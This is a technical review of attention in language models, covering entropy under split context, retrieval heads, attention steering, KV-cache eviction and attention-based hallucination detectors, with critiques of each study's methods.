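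The entropy of the question's attention rose with the number of blocks. Separately encoded tokens had shorter key vectors, especially at the start of each block, which made the attention scores smaller and the weights more even. On a text prediction test, the correlation between entropy and perplexity was about 0.95. A high correlation is unsurprising, because both rise with the number of blocks, as would any other measure of the damage from splitting the text.

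Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that correlation doesn't imply causation, and tried to lower the entropy in two ways. First, they put the same short instruction before every block, so that the blocks shared an attention sink instead of each forming its own. Second, they let the question attend only to the blocks that received the most attention, usually two. Both methods lowered the entropy and recovered some accuracy, especially with many blocks. Selecting blocks worked better for finding facts, while the shared instruction worked better for classification, which draws on many examples.

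Selection sometimes brought the entropy below that of the unsplit text, but accuracy didn't recover to the same extent. With 64 blocks, recall of hidden items reached at most 24.9%. Lower entropy didn't always improve accuracy. Selecting one block instead of five narrows attention further, but it cut classification accuracy from 36.0% to 26.0%.

Neither remedy changes only entropy, since the shared instruction also alters the key vectors and selection also removes irrelevant text. In another test, the researchers gave the model the keys it would have computed from the unsplit text, but kept the value vectors from the separate blocks. Except in text prediction, this didn't always work better than the two remedies. Splitting the text therefore also damages the value vectors, which aren't used to calculate entropy.

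### Positions and distractors

Sharpening helps only if the relevant token already has the highest score. Unfamiliar positions can reduce its lead, and distractors (irrelevant passages that resemble the right one) can outscore it. The table shows the relevant token's weight among 10,001 tokens before and after halving the temperature.

| Scores | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| It leads all others by 5 | 0.015 | 0.69 |
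| Unfamiliar positions cut its lead to 1 | 0.0003 | 0.0007 |
| It leads most others by 5 but trails one distractor by 1 | 0.014 | 0.11 |

In the last case, the distractor's weight rises from 0.04 to 0.84. The entropy falls sharply, but most of the attention now goes to the wrong token.

*Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026) notes that most analyses attribute RoPE's failures beyond the training length to unfamiliar rotations. Position encoding and the dispersion of attention both seem to matter. *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) tested how well models found a hidden number using several position encodings, each with and without Scalable-Softmax. Scalable-Softmax improved results for almost all the encodings, but the same encoding performed best with and without it.

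In one comparison from *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026), a model trained with ordinary YaRN scored 89.1% at its training length and 44.1% at the longest length tested. Randomizing the position numbers during training raised these scores to 96.0% and 68.8%, which is still a drop of 27 points. Both versions use YaRN, which includes a lower temperature for long texts, so the improvement comes from better preparation for unfamiliar positions.

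Accuracy also depends on where the answer appears in the text. Chi and colleagues gave Flan-T5-XL 30 documents, one of which contained the answer. Accuracy was 58.4% when that document came first, 39.9% when it was near the middle and 54.8% when it came last. Lowering the temperature to restore the largest attention weight helped most around the middle, as expected if distant text on both sides competes for attention. But the gap between the first position and the middle shrank only from 18.5 points to 16.0, so dispersion explains little of it.

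There is less evidence about distractors, but the needle test gives some indication. Its harder version hides the fact in real essays instead of repeated filler sentences, so more of the surrounding tokens are plausible targets for a head's attention. ASEntmax found the fact 99.4% of the time in essays of 2,000 tokens, but only 25.4% of the time in essays of 8,000 tokens. In 8,000 tokens of filler, it found the fact 99.8% of the time.

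## Does directing attention to chosen tokens improve retrieval?

If a model fails to use a fact in its prompt, one possible remedy is to make its attention heads attend more to that fact. This changes where attention lands, whereas entropy measures only how concentrated it is. Many methods do it by adding a bias δ to the attention scores of chosen tokens. If those tokens together hold a share m of a head's attention, the new share is

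m′ = m e^δ / (m e^δ + 1 − m).

Directing attention to a chosen token can raise or lower entropy, depending on the starting weights and the size of the bias. In a head with weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, adding a bias of 1.95 to the second token's score before the softmax makes its weight equal to the first token's, at 0.44 each, and raises the entropy from 0.94 to 1.07 nats. Doubling the bias gives the second token a weight of 0.84 and lowers the entropy to 0.54 nats. Researchers therefore can't test the effect of high or low entropy by redirecting attention unless they also measure the entropy.

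### More attention to function words

Articles, prepositions and punctuation marks carry little meaning, but some researchers think these function tokens help a model pass information along a sentence. Dangal and Shakya tested this idea in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*. They added a bias of up to 2 to the attention scores of every function token, in all heads and layers.

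| Model | Runs | Effect of the bias |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant gain |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant gain |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Harm of up to 5.0 points |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | Gains of up to 2.8 points at short distances, losses of up to 1.5 at longer ones, about zero overall |

The bias did raise average attention to function words at a distance of five tokens, by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in LLaMA-1B. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words matter because of the information in their vectors, not because of how much attention they receive.

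The evidence for this is limited. The models have at most 3.2 billion parameters and were not trained to follow instructions, and the evidence of harm in LLaMA-3B comes from only two runs. Dangal and Shakya checked the rise in attention only at distance 5, though many of the null results come from distances of 40 to 90. The rise is also surprisingly small. If function words held half of a head's attention, a bias of 2 would increase each one's weight by 76%. The starting values nearly match the average for all tokens at that distance, so the check may have included words other than function words. The table reports points of "degradation", but the paper's only formula for degradation is the fall in attention with distance, so it is unclear what the points measure.

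### Adding a comma

Dangal and Shakya also inserted commas between neighboring content words, roughly at clause boundaries. In GPT-2, at a distance of 80 tokens, the commas lowered the probability of the correct word by 0.007, while inserting random content words lowered it by 0.029. In LLaMA-3B, at a distance of 50 tokens, the commas moved the correct word up about 3,300 places in the model's ranking of 128,000 possible tokens, compared with 280 places for random insertions.

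Dangal and Shakya attribute the difference between the two experiments to what an extra token provides. Each layer computes a new vector for an inserted comma using the words before it, and later tokens can attend to that vector. A bias adds no position and only changes how much attention the model gives to existing ones.

This is plausible, but the contrast is less sharp than that. A bias in every layer also changes the existing vectors, because function words attend to one another. The random words were inserted at random positions, which probably disrupted the sentence more than a well-placed comma would. Position clearly mattered, since commas at clause boundaries worked better than commas every 10 or 20 tokens.

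### Does falling attention predict worse retrieval?

A separate test gave each model four sentences with invented names, separated by text from Wikipedia, and then a cue for one of the names. The model succeeded if it ranked the right name above the other three. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Dangal and Shakya compared the results with how quickly average attention falls with distance.

| Model | Fall in attention from distance 5 to 80 | Success at distance 10 | At 50 | At 80 |
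|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.8% | 14.5% | 15.5% | 10.0% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.7% | 35.5% | 44.0% | 58.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 81.7% | 36.0% | 67.0% | 84.0% |

They conclude that the fall in attention doesn't predict retrieval, and describe OPT's lead over LLaMA-1B as the opposite of what the fall would predict. The table doesn't support that description, because attention falls least in OPT, which retrieves best, and most in GPT-2, which retrieves worst. These results are consistent with a relationship between the fall in attention and retrieval, though three models that differ in many other ways can't establish one.

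The results within each model are better evidence for the conclusion. LLaMA-1B and OPT retrieved names more accurately when the target sentence was further from the cue, even though average attention was lower at those distances. However, the target sentence was then also further from the last wrong name, which may have made the two easier to tell apart.

Average attention at a given distance is also a poor guide to attention to the fact itself, which *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) measured directly. Each prompt contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for the code. Liu picked the eight heads that attended most to this statement in a short prompt, then tracked their attention to it as the surrounding text changed. In 126,473 trials on five models, the logarithm of this attention explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how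 much the right code's probability fell, compared with 2% to 8% for the logarithm of the prompt's length.

Most of this relationship comes from prompts in which another statement gives the river a different code. These prompts don't indicate which code is correct, so part of the measured failure comes from the ambiguity of the question. In prompts without a conflict, where losses were small, attention explained only 2% to 10% of the variation. Liu didn't change the attention, and describes the evidence as predictive rather than causal.

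### Retrieval heads

Causal evidence comes from experiments that remove particular heads. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for heads that copy facts from the prompt into the answer. In needle tests, a head scored a point for each needle token that the model generated while the head gave that token its largest attention weight. The head's retrieval score is its points divided by the number of tokens in the needle, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

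After about 600 tests per model, only 3% to 6% of heads had an average score above 0.1. Disabling the top 50 or so, about 5% of all heads, brought every model's needle score below 50 out of 100. Disabling random heads did much less damage. In Mistral-7B, removing retrieval heads also reduced the F1 score for questions about news articles by up to 23.1%. Removing them hurt answers to reasoning problems when the model wrote out its steps, but made little difference when it answered immediately. This may be because written reasoning requires the model to keep looking back at the question.

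When a model invented an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the attention sink at the first token. Their entropy can be as low then as when they attend to the needle.

Random heads are an imperfect control because they may come from less important layers. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) instead compares removing retrieval heads from Qwen and Gemma models with removing the same number of other heads from the same layers. Removing the retrieval heads still did more damage to the models' ability to produce the next relevant entry from a list.

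The heads responsible also change from one token to the next. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li et al., 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B used about 13 of its 1,024 heads for retrieval at a typical step, but 238 different heads over all the steps. Disabling the heads active at each step hurt retrieval more than disabling a similar number of the heads that score highest on average. This comparison somewhat favors the active heads, because the researchers chose them after seeing which token the model was about to copy. As the researchers disabled more of the active heads, other retrieval heads took over, but accuracy still fell from 100% to zero once they had disabled 20.

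Disabling a head removes everything it contributes. These experiments therefore show that models depend on retrieval heads, but not that giving a fact more attention would improve the answer.

### Steering attention toward marked text

*Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduces PASTA, a method that lets a user mark part of a prompt as important. In selected heads, PASTA multiplies the attention weights of all unmarked tokens by 0.01, then rescales all the weights to sum to one. This is equivalent to adding ln 100, or about 4.6, to the marked tokens' attention scores before the softmax. Marked text that held 5% of a head's attention would then hold 84%.

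To choose which heads to steer, the researchers steered each head separately on 1,000 examples from each of several tasks and kept those that helped on every task. Steering 50 to 100 heads gave the best results in LLaMA-7B. The following results use heads selected without data from the task being tested.

| Task | Marked text | Without steering | With PASTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in JSON, a data format: valid format | Instruction | 60.0% | 88.2% |
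| Answer in JSON: correct answer | Instruction | 54.9% | 49.1% |
| Replace "he" and "she" with "they" | Instruction | 71.8% | 83.7% |
| Name a person's occupation | First sentence of the biography | 87.4% | 93.5% |
| Prefer a new fact to an outdated one | New fact | 58.5% | 98.8% |

The improvement on new facts is large, while putting asterisks around the fact in the prompt had almost no effect. But directing more attention to one part of a prompt leaves less for the rest. In the JSON task, the model followed the instruction more often but answered correctly less often, probably because it attended less to the biography that contained the answer. Steering every head made it produce valid JSON less often than it did without steering.

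PASTA also requires the user to already know which text matters. It shows that a model can make better use of a passage someone has pointed out, a task that is easier than finding the passage.

Testing every head is slow, so *Model Tells Itself Where to Attend* (2024) first tests whole layers and then only the heads in the best ones. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, testing every layer and then the heads in the best six takes 224 tests instead of 1,024.

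*Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (Li, Niu et al., 2026) repeated several of the PASTA tests on newer models. PASTA raised Qwen3-4B's preference for the new fact from 45.0% to 97.2%, but raised Gemma3-12B's only from 45.3% to 68.3%. The paper's own method, SEKA, reached about 99% on both models. SEKA changes the key vectors of marked tokens along directions associated with relevance, so it works with fast attention software such as FlashAttention.

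An ablation suggests that the choice of heads matters. On the strictest version of the pronoun task, Qwen3-4B scored 90.5% without steering. Steering it along random directions instead of the learned ones lowered the score to 88.7% when limited to the selected heads, and to 37.0% without head selection.

The researchers also gave models 30 passages, only one of which contained the answer. Marking roughly the middle 20 with SEKA greatly improved accuracy when the answer was among them. Marking all 30 could slightly worsen the models' weakness at finding answers in the middle. PASTA generally scored below the unsteered model in both setups. Marking two-thirds of the passages doesn't identify the right one, so SEKA's improvement probably comes from countering the models' preference for the beginning and end.

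Unintended shifts in attention can also damage retrieval. Activation steering adds a vector to a model's internal states to change its style or behavior, and can shift its attention as a side effect. In *Don't Lose Focus* (2026), ordinary steering sharply reduced needle retrieval beyond 4,000 tokens, while a version designed to limit the attention shift reduced it less.

### Letting retrieval heads choose the tokens

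Users wouldn't need to mark the relevant text if the model could identify it. *DySCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that retrieval heads often can. It tested Qwen3-8B on following a path through a long list of connections. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, the model's accuracy at a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. Its retrieval heads still usually ranked the right connection among the top 5%, but gave it much less attention than in shorter lists.

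DySCO uses their ranking to redirect the whole model before it generates each token:

1. It runs the model as far as the middle layers and averages the attention of 16 retrieval heads, including some of their attention from earlier steps.
2. It selects the smallest set of tokens that holds about 95% of this attention, up to a limit of 8,192 tokens.
3. It runs the full model with a fixed bias on the selected tokens in every head, and generates the next token.

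The method was tested on the path task with 16,000 tokens and on LongBench v2, a set of difficult questions about long documents, with about 64,000 tokens.

| Qwen3-8B | Path task | LongBench v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 19% | 43.4% |
| Random heads choose the tokens | 20% | 47.0% |
| Retrieval heads choose once, at the start | 23% | 47.5% |
| Retrieval heads choose at every step | 33% | 51.2% |

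Lowering the attention temperature raised the path score only to 25%, so on this task moving attention toward the right tokens helped more than concentrating it. The two methods may also have changed the entropy by different amounts, so the comparison doesn't fully separate these effects. At 32,000 tokens, DySCO raised the model's score on the full path only from 1% to 2%.

DySCO adds a bias in every head, as Dangal and Shakya's intervention does, so biasing all the heads doesn't necessarily prevent a benefit. The choice of tokens more likely explains the different results, since a function word rarely contains the answer to a question. But the experiments used different models and tasks, and nobody has compared the two choices directly.

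### Discarding tokens that receive little attention

Memory-saving methods delete the cached keys and values of some tokens, often those that have received the least attention, so they offer a practical test of whether attention measures importance. Dangal and Shakya warn that deleting tokens by this rule could discard some whose vectors still matter, though they didn't test this.

*H2O* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) adds up the attention each token has received so far. It fills half of the cache with the tokens that have the highest totals, called heavy hitters, and the other half with the most recent tokens. On four multiple-choice tests, OPT-30B performed almost as well with a fifth of its cache as with the full cache.

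| Cache | COPA | OpenBookQA | PIQA | Winogrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 85.0% | 43.2% | 78.5% | 70.2% |
| Most recent 20% | 48.0% | 25.2% | 55.8% | 49.2% |
| H2O, 20% | 84.0% | 43.0% | 78.5% | 69.1% |

The model performed close to chance when its cache kept only the most recent tokens. But that cache also drops the attention sink, and losing the sink can by itself make a model fail. H2O would normally keep the sink because it receives so much attention, so some of H2O's advantage may come from that rather than from finding informative tokens. On a long book, H2O predicted text better than a cache of only the sinks and recent tokens, so keeping the sink probably doesn't explain the whole advantage.

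Adding up attention also favors older tokens, which have had more chances to receive it. *Learning how to Forget* (2026) corrects for this by dividing each total by the token's time in the cache. It notes that few people use H2O despite its good results, and that existing implementations are slow.

*SnapKV* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the attention from the last few tokens of the prompt, which often contain the question. These tokens attend to much the same text as the model does while writing its answer. With 1,024 cached entries for the prompt, a model found the needle reliably in texts of up to 140,000 tokens and lost only a little accuracy up to 380,000.

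SnapKV kept different tokens for different questions about the same document, so a token's importance depends on the question and has to be measured for each one. Keeping only the individual tokens with the most attention worked poorly. The model might retain a phone number's country code and hallucinate the rest, so SnapKV also keeps neighboring tokens.

These methods can work even though attention is an incomplete measure of importance. If a head deletes token i and rescales the other weights, its output changes by

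aᵢ / (1 − aᵢ) × (o − vᵢ),

where aᵢ is the token's weight, vᵢ its value vector and o the original output. *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) uses this relationship to decide which tokens to keep. A token with a weight of 0.001 can have little direct effect unless its value vector is extremely far from the output. A token with a weight of 0.5 may have a large effect, or none at all if its value vector equals the output. Low attention is therefore fairly good evidence that a token is safe to delete for now, while high attention is weaker evidence that it matters. Neither guarantees anything about later steps, when the model may need a token it previously ignored.

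Newer methods therefore take value vectors into account. *SelKV* (2026), for example, avoids keeping tokens that receive a lot of attention but have near-zero value vectors. *When Does Value-Aware KV Eviction Help?* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this kind of correction adds across 16 tasks, three models and two cache sizes. It kept SnapKV's other settings but ranked blocks of text by the estimated change in output from deleting them.

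The new ranking improved the score in 72.6% of the cases where SnapKV had done worse than the full cache, but in only 32.4% of the others. Even in the first group, the average gain was just 0.69 points when the evidence didn't depend on several connected passages. When it did, scores fell by an average of 0.59 points, probably because ranking blocks separately can keep one piece of the evidence and delete another.

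## Detecting hallucination from attention

Language models sometimes produce statements that are false or that their sources don't support, which researchers call hallucinations. A factual error is a false claim about the world, such as when a model names the wrong capital city. A faithfulness error conflicts with text in the prompt, such as when a summary changes the date in a report. Either error can occur without the other. If a document in the prompt gives the wrong date for a battle, a model that repeats it is faithful to the document but factually wrong.

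Attention should reveal more about faithfulness errors than about errors in answers from memory. When the prompt contains the evidence, some attention heads have to attend to it for the model to use it, and their weights may show whether they did. When a model answers from memory, there is no passage to attend to. In a 2026 comparison of detectors, attention entropy worked well on a benchmark with evidence in the prompt and poorly on three benchmarks without it, but answer length could explain much of this result.

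### Attention entropy on four benchmarks

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) tested several detectors on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each benchmark provided 400 items, about half correct and half wrong. HaluEval puts a passage of evidence before each question. TruthfulQA contains questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. FEVER contains claims that Wikipedia supports or refutes, and a synthetic benchmark covers simple facts such as capitals and chemical symbols.

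Aiersilan added a ready-made answer to each prompt instead of having the model generate one. The model was then run once on each prompt and answer, and measurements were taken at the answer's last token. The attention detector averages the attention entropy of all the heads in a layer at that token and treats a high average as a sign of hallucination. Aiersilan measured this average only in the first, middle and last layers.

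For comparison, a linear classifier took as input the token's hidden state, the vector that represents the token after a given layer. It learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each number in the vector. The table shows the range of AUROC across the three models.

| Benchmark | Evidence in prompt | Attention entropy | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Yes | 0.87–0.94 | 0.997–0.998 |
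| TruthfulQA | No | 0.49–0.60 | 0.90–0.92 |
| FEVER | No | 0.58–0.69 | 0.92–0.96 |
| Synthetic | No | 0.64–0.77 | 0.998–1.00 |

Each entropy score comes from the best of the three layers, which slightly overstates how well the method performs. On HaluEval the best layer was always the first. On the other datasets it was usually the middle or last, and it varied between models.

Aiersilan explains the signal by saying that attention concentrates on the relevant tokens when the passage supports the answer. This is hard to reconcile with the signal being strongest in the first layer, where queries and keys come from vectors that each represent a single token, before any information has moved between tokens. The last token's attention in that layer therefore depends on which token it is, which other tokens are present and where they are, but not on the meaning of the answer as a whole.

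A first-layer head could still match words. If an answer ends in "Nixon" and the passage mentions Nixon, the head may attend sharply to the name. But it could also respond to a trivial difference in punctuation, which might be enough to separate correct answers from wrong ones if correct answers tended to end in a name and wrong ones in a full stop.

### What the paired design can and can't test

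Aiersilan's design pairs a correct and a wrong answer to the same question, so a detector can't succeed merely by recognizing hard questions. But it can use any consistent difference between the correct and wrong answers, including their length, their style or who wrote them.

The design also explains why some well-known methods did no better than guessing, with AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.54. These methods sample several new answers to a question and measure how much those answers differ. They don't use the ready-made answer, so they give correct and wrong answers to the same question the same score, apart from random variation. Aiersilan points out that they measure the model's uncertainty about the question, not whether a particular answer is true. The result is therefore not evidence against these methods.

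The linear classifier's scores should also be read with some caution. Aiersilan randomly split the items in each class into training and test sets, so two answers to the same question could end up in different sets. The synthetic benchmark has 400 items but only 78 facts, each of which yields one true and one false statement. Unless the wording varies, many statements must repeat, and a classifier could score well by recognizing ones it saw in training. The result on TruthfulQA is more convincing, although Aiersilan didn't test whether a classifier trained on one benchmark works on another.

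The gap between the two columns also does not prove that attention contains less information than hidden states, because the classifier is trained on labels and uses thousands of numbers, while the entropy detector uses a single number without training.

### Answer length as a detector

Aiersilan didn't control for answer length. *Self-Attention as Transport* (Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura, 2026) measured how well length alone identifies hallucinations in 300 samples from each of three benchmarks. The last column repeats Aiersilan's results for comparison.

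| Benchmark | Length alone | Attention entropy |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.96 | 0.87–0.94 |
| MedHallu (medical questions) | 0.74 | not tested |
| TruthfulQA | 0.56 | 0.49–0.60 |

Counting the tokens in an answer detects hallucination better than attention entropy on HaluEval, and both methods perform close to chance on TruthfulQA. We would expect this if the entropy detector mostly responded to length, or to something correlated with it. These results don't prove that explanation, because the two studies used different samples and neither tested Aiersilan's detector on answers of equal length.

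The automatic growth of entropy with text length is probably too small to explain the result by itself. If the passage and question take up 150 tokens, the correct answer 3 and the wrong answer 15, the maximum possible entropy at the last token is ln 153 with the correct answer and ln 165 with the wrong one, a difference of only 0.08 nats. Differences in length between passages would probably have a much larger effect. Features that go with longer answers, such as a full sentence with a full stop, seem a more likely cause.

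Length is also informative when models write their own answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared established detectors with simple measures of length on three sets of factual questions. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer was correct. The comparison uses average AUROCs from prompts that included five example answers.

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
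| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Mean length of several answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length across answers | 0.751 | 0.610 |

Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread over the groups. EigenScore measures how much the hidden states of sampled answers differ. For Mistral, mean length beat every detector tested except semantic entropy. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, so much of its success may be due to length.

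Some of the length effect may come from refusals, which the study counts as hallucinations even though they contain no made-up facts. A refusal such as "I don't have enough information to answer" is longer than an answer such as "1813". Llama declined to answer 692 of 3,610 questions in one set and 924 of 4,150 in another.

The labeling method can make the problem much worse. Many evaluations use ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, and count low scores as hallucinations. If the reference is "1813", the correct answer "*Pride and Prejudice* was published in 1813" gets a low score because of its extra words. In tests without example answers, the length of Mistral's answers predicted ROUGE labels with an average AUROC of 0.91, but GPT-4o-mini's labels with only 0.64. Human judgments agreed much better with GPT-4o-mini's labels than with ROUGE's.

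*The Illusion of Progress* didn't test attention-based detectors, but attention entropy also depends on text length, even after normalization. An average over a whole answer includes more late positions when the answer is longer, and at those positions the model can attend to more text. A new entropy-based detector should at least detect hallucinations better than answer length alone does on the same answers.

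### Comparing answers of similar length

Dahlem and colleagues tried to remove the effect of answer length. They sorted answers into groups of similar length, fitted a line relating the detector's score to length within each group, and subtracted the fitted value from each score. They then calculated the AUROC within each group and averaged the results, giving more weight to groups with more pairs of hallucinated and correct answers. The correction lowered the AUROC by as much as 0.28.

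HaluEval provides little usable data even for this correction, because almost none of the shortest quarter of answers are hallucinated, while about 99% of the longest quarter are. The comparison therefore depends mainly on answers of medium length, which include both hallucinated and non-hallucinated ones.

Some signal remained after correcting for length. Dahlem and colleagues mainly study conductance, which measures how easily attention carries information between different parts of a text. It is low when attention creates a bottleneck and high when attention is diffuse. Their best conductance measures had length-controlled AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.84, but hallucination was linked to low conductance on HaluEval and high conductance on MedHallu.

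These figures use whichever direction fits the labels, so they can't fall below 0.5. Someone using such a detector on a new kind of text would need labelled examples to know which direction to use.

### Models differ too

The direction can also depend on the model. In *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*, Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues (2026) asked four models factual questions from TruthfulQA and NQ-Open, a set of real Google searches, and used GPT-4 to judge the answers the models wrote.

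| Model | Entropy in hallucinated answers | Attention of tokens to themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Higher | Lower in most heads |
| Mistral 7B | Higher, with a smaller difference | Lower in most heads |
| Phi-4 | Little or no difference | Higher in most heads |
| Qwen3-32B | Little or no difference | Higher in most heads |

A threshold that works for Llama could therefore be useless for Phi-4. The reason for the difference is unclear because the models differ in size and training, and Qwen3-32B also writes out its reasoning before answering. Models can also hallucinate when attention entropy is low. In needle tests by Wu and colleagues, retrieval heads attended mostly to the attention sink when a model invented an answer.

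Jalilifard and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on several attention measurements from each head, including "outgoingness", which is low when tokens attend mostly to themselves. Adding entropy to the outgoingness measurements improved the AUROC in all 16 combinations of model, benchmark and sampling setting, but only by 0.004 to 0.017. Phi-4's AUROC rose by at least 0.011 each time, even though its average entropy hardly differed between correct and hallucinated answers. Averaging over all heads hides the few where entropy does differ, but a classifier can still use them.

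The entropy feature also contains information about length. Jalilifard and colleagues use the joint entropy of a head's whole attention map, which treats all the weights for all the tokens as one set of probabilities. If the text has T tokens and each token's weights add up to one, every weight has to be divided by T. The joint entropy is then

−Σᵢⱼ (aᵢⱼ / T) ln(aᵢⱼ / T) = ln T + (1/T) Σᵢ Hᵢ,

where Hᵢ is the attention entropy of token i. Doubling the length of the text adds 0.69 nats even if the average entropy of its tokens stays the same. The paper describes its features as independent of response length, but this is true only of how many features there are. Part of the small gain from adding entropy could simply be a gain from adding length.

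### Entropy spikes in mathematical reasoning

In *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, More and Pawar (2026) looked for changes in attention entropy as a model solves a math problem. For each token of the solution, they averaged the entropy of the heads in each layer, then took the standard deviation across layers. They called the result "temporal attention dispersion", although it measures variation across layers at a single token, not variation over time.

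They gave one classifier this measure, the mean and maximum entropy over the solution, and a measure of attention confidence. A second classifier used only the model's output, including its predictive entropy. Both predicted whether the final answer would be wrong. The problems came from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH-500 (competition problems).

| Problems and model | Output only (AUROC) | Attention (AUROC) | Gain |
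|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.690 | 0.699 | 0.009 |
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.626 | 0.675 | 0.049 |
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.582 | 0.658 | 0.076 |

On MATH-500, the attention classifier's AUROC fell from 0.675 to 0.658 with the larger model, but the output classifier's fell further. The largest gain therefore isn't a sign that attention became more informative in the larger model. The result for that model also comes from only 254 problems.

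A high maximum entropy predicted a wrong answer, while a high mean entropy predicted a correct one. More and Pawar interpret this as evidence that sudden spikes in entropy accompany breakdowns in reasoning. Solution length could produce a similar pattern, because a longer solution has more tokens at which a spike can occur, and its later tokens have more preceding text to attend to. The study used raw entropy and didn't control for length. Adding the number of tokens to the output classifier would be a simple test of this explanation.

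Hallucination also has a broader meaning than usual in these results. The classifiers predict any wrong final answer, including one caused by an arithmetic mistake, so they detect mathematical errors in general rather than invented facts.

### Attention to the prompt

Other detectors measure where attention goes rather than how widely it spreads. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) compares several of them. The simplest, Lookback Lens (Chuang et al., 2024), measures how much a model attends to its prompt.

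1. For each token of the answer, take a head's average attention weight per prompt token, C, and its average weight per token of the answer so far, R.
2. Calculate the lookback ratio, C / (C + R).
3. Repeat this for every head and average the ratios over the answer.
4. Train a classifier on the averages to recognize hallucinated answers.

The lookback ratio can distinguish heads that entropy can't. A head that puts all its attention on one token has zero entropy whether that token is in the prompt or the answer, but its lookback ratio is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. However, the ratio doesn't show which part of the prompt the head attended to. A head that attends only to a sink at the start of the prompt also has a ratio of 1, even though it puts no attention on the evidence.

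Answer length also affects this measure. Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to a 100-token prompt and 40% to the answer so far. When the answer has 10 tokens, C is 0.006 and R is 0.04, so the ratio is 0.13. When it has 40 tokens, R falls to 0.01 and the ratio rises to 0.38. The head then appears to rely more on the prompt, even though it still gives the prompt 60% of its attention.

### Laplacian eigenvalues

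Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, treat attention as a network of tokens, with attention weights as the strengths of the links between them. Their detector, LapEigvals, uses the eigenvalues of the network's Laplacian, a matrix used to find bottlenecks in networks. They chose the Laplacian because they suspected that hallucinations come from disrupted information flow.

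Let aᵤᵢ be the attention that token u gives to token i, and let A be the table of these weights for a text of T tokens. The Laplacian is L = D − A, where D has nonzero entries only on its diagonal:

dᵢ = (1 / (T − i + 1)) Σᵤ₌ᵢᵀ aᵤᵢ.

This is the average attention that token i receives from itself and every later token. It is the token's sink score, sᵢ, the usual measure of how strongly a token acts as an attention sink.

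In a language model, tokens can't attend to later ones, so every entry of A above the diagonal is zero. The same is true of L. For such a triangular matrix, the determinant of L − λI is the product of its diagonal entries:

det(L − λI) = Πᵢ (sᵢ − aᵢᵢ − λ).

The eigenvalues are the values of λ that make this product zero, so

λᵢ = sᵢ − aᵢᵢ.

Each eigenvalue is a token's sink score minus its attention to itself. For example, suppose the first of three tokens attends only to itself, the second has weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the third has weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

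| Token | Sink score | Attention to itself | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.80 | 1.00 | −0.20 |
| 2 | (0.2 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

The first token can attend only to itself, so its eigenvalue is s₁ − 1, which is never above zero however strong a sink the token is. LapEigvals uses only the largest eigenvalues from each head, so it will often leave out the strongest sink in the text. The eigenvalues also contain no information about links between particular pairs of tokens, even though the method is meant to find bottlenecks in a network.

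The detector sorts the eigenvalues in each head, keeps between 5 and 100 of the largest, and trains a classifier on the values from all heads and layers. On Llama-3.1-8B, its AUROC ranged from 0.79 to 0.89 across six question sets.

The same study shows the benefit of keeping heads separate. An earlier detector, AttentionScore, sums the logarithms of tokens' attention to themselves over all heads. Its AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B was 0.49 to 0.59, while a classifier given the same measurement separately for each head reached 0.75 to 0.84. Some of that improvement comes from learning from labels, but summing over heads, like averaging their entropy, also lets opposite patterns cancel out.

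### SinkProbe

Since the eigenvalues turned out to be adjusted sink scores, the next step was to use the sink scores directly. SinkProbe, the detector in the 2026 paper by Binkowski and colleagues, trains a classifier on the highest sink scores from each head, without recording which tokens they belong to. It had the highest AUROC in 23 of 28 combinations of model and benchmark, but its gain over the next best method was usually below 2% and often smaller than the variation between test runs.

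A version of the classifier built to use as few features as possible needed only 1% to 4% of the scores, so the information is concentrated in a few heads and tokens.

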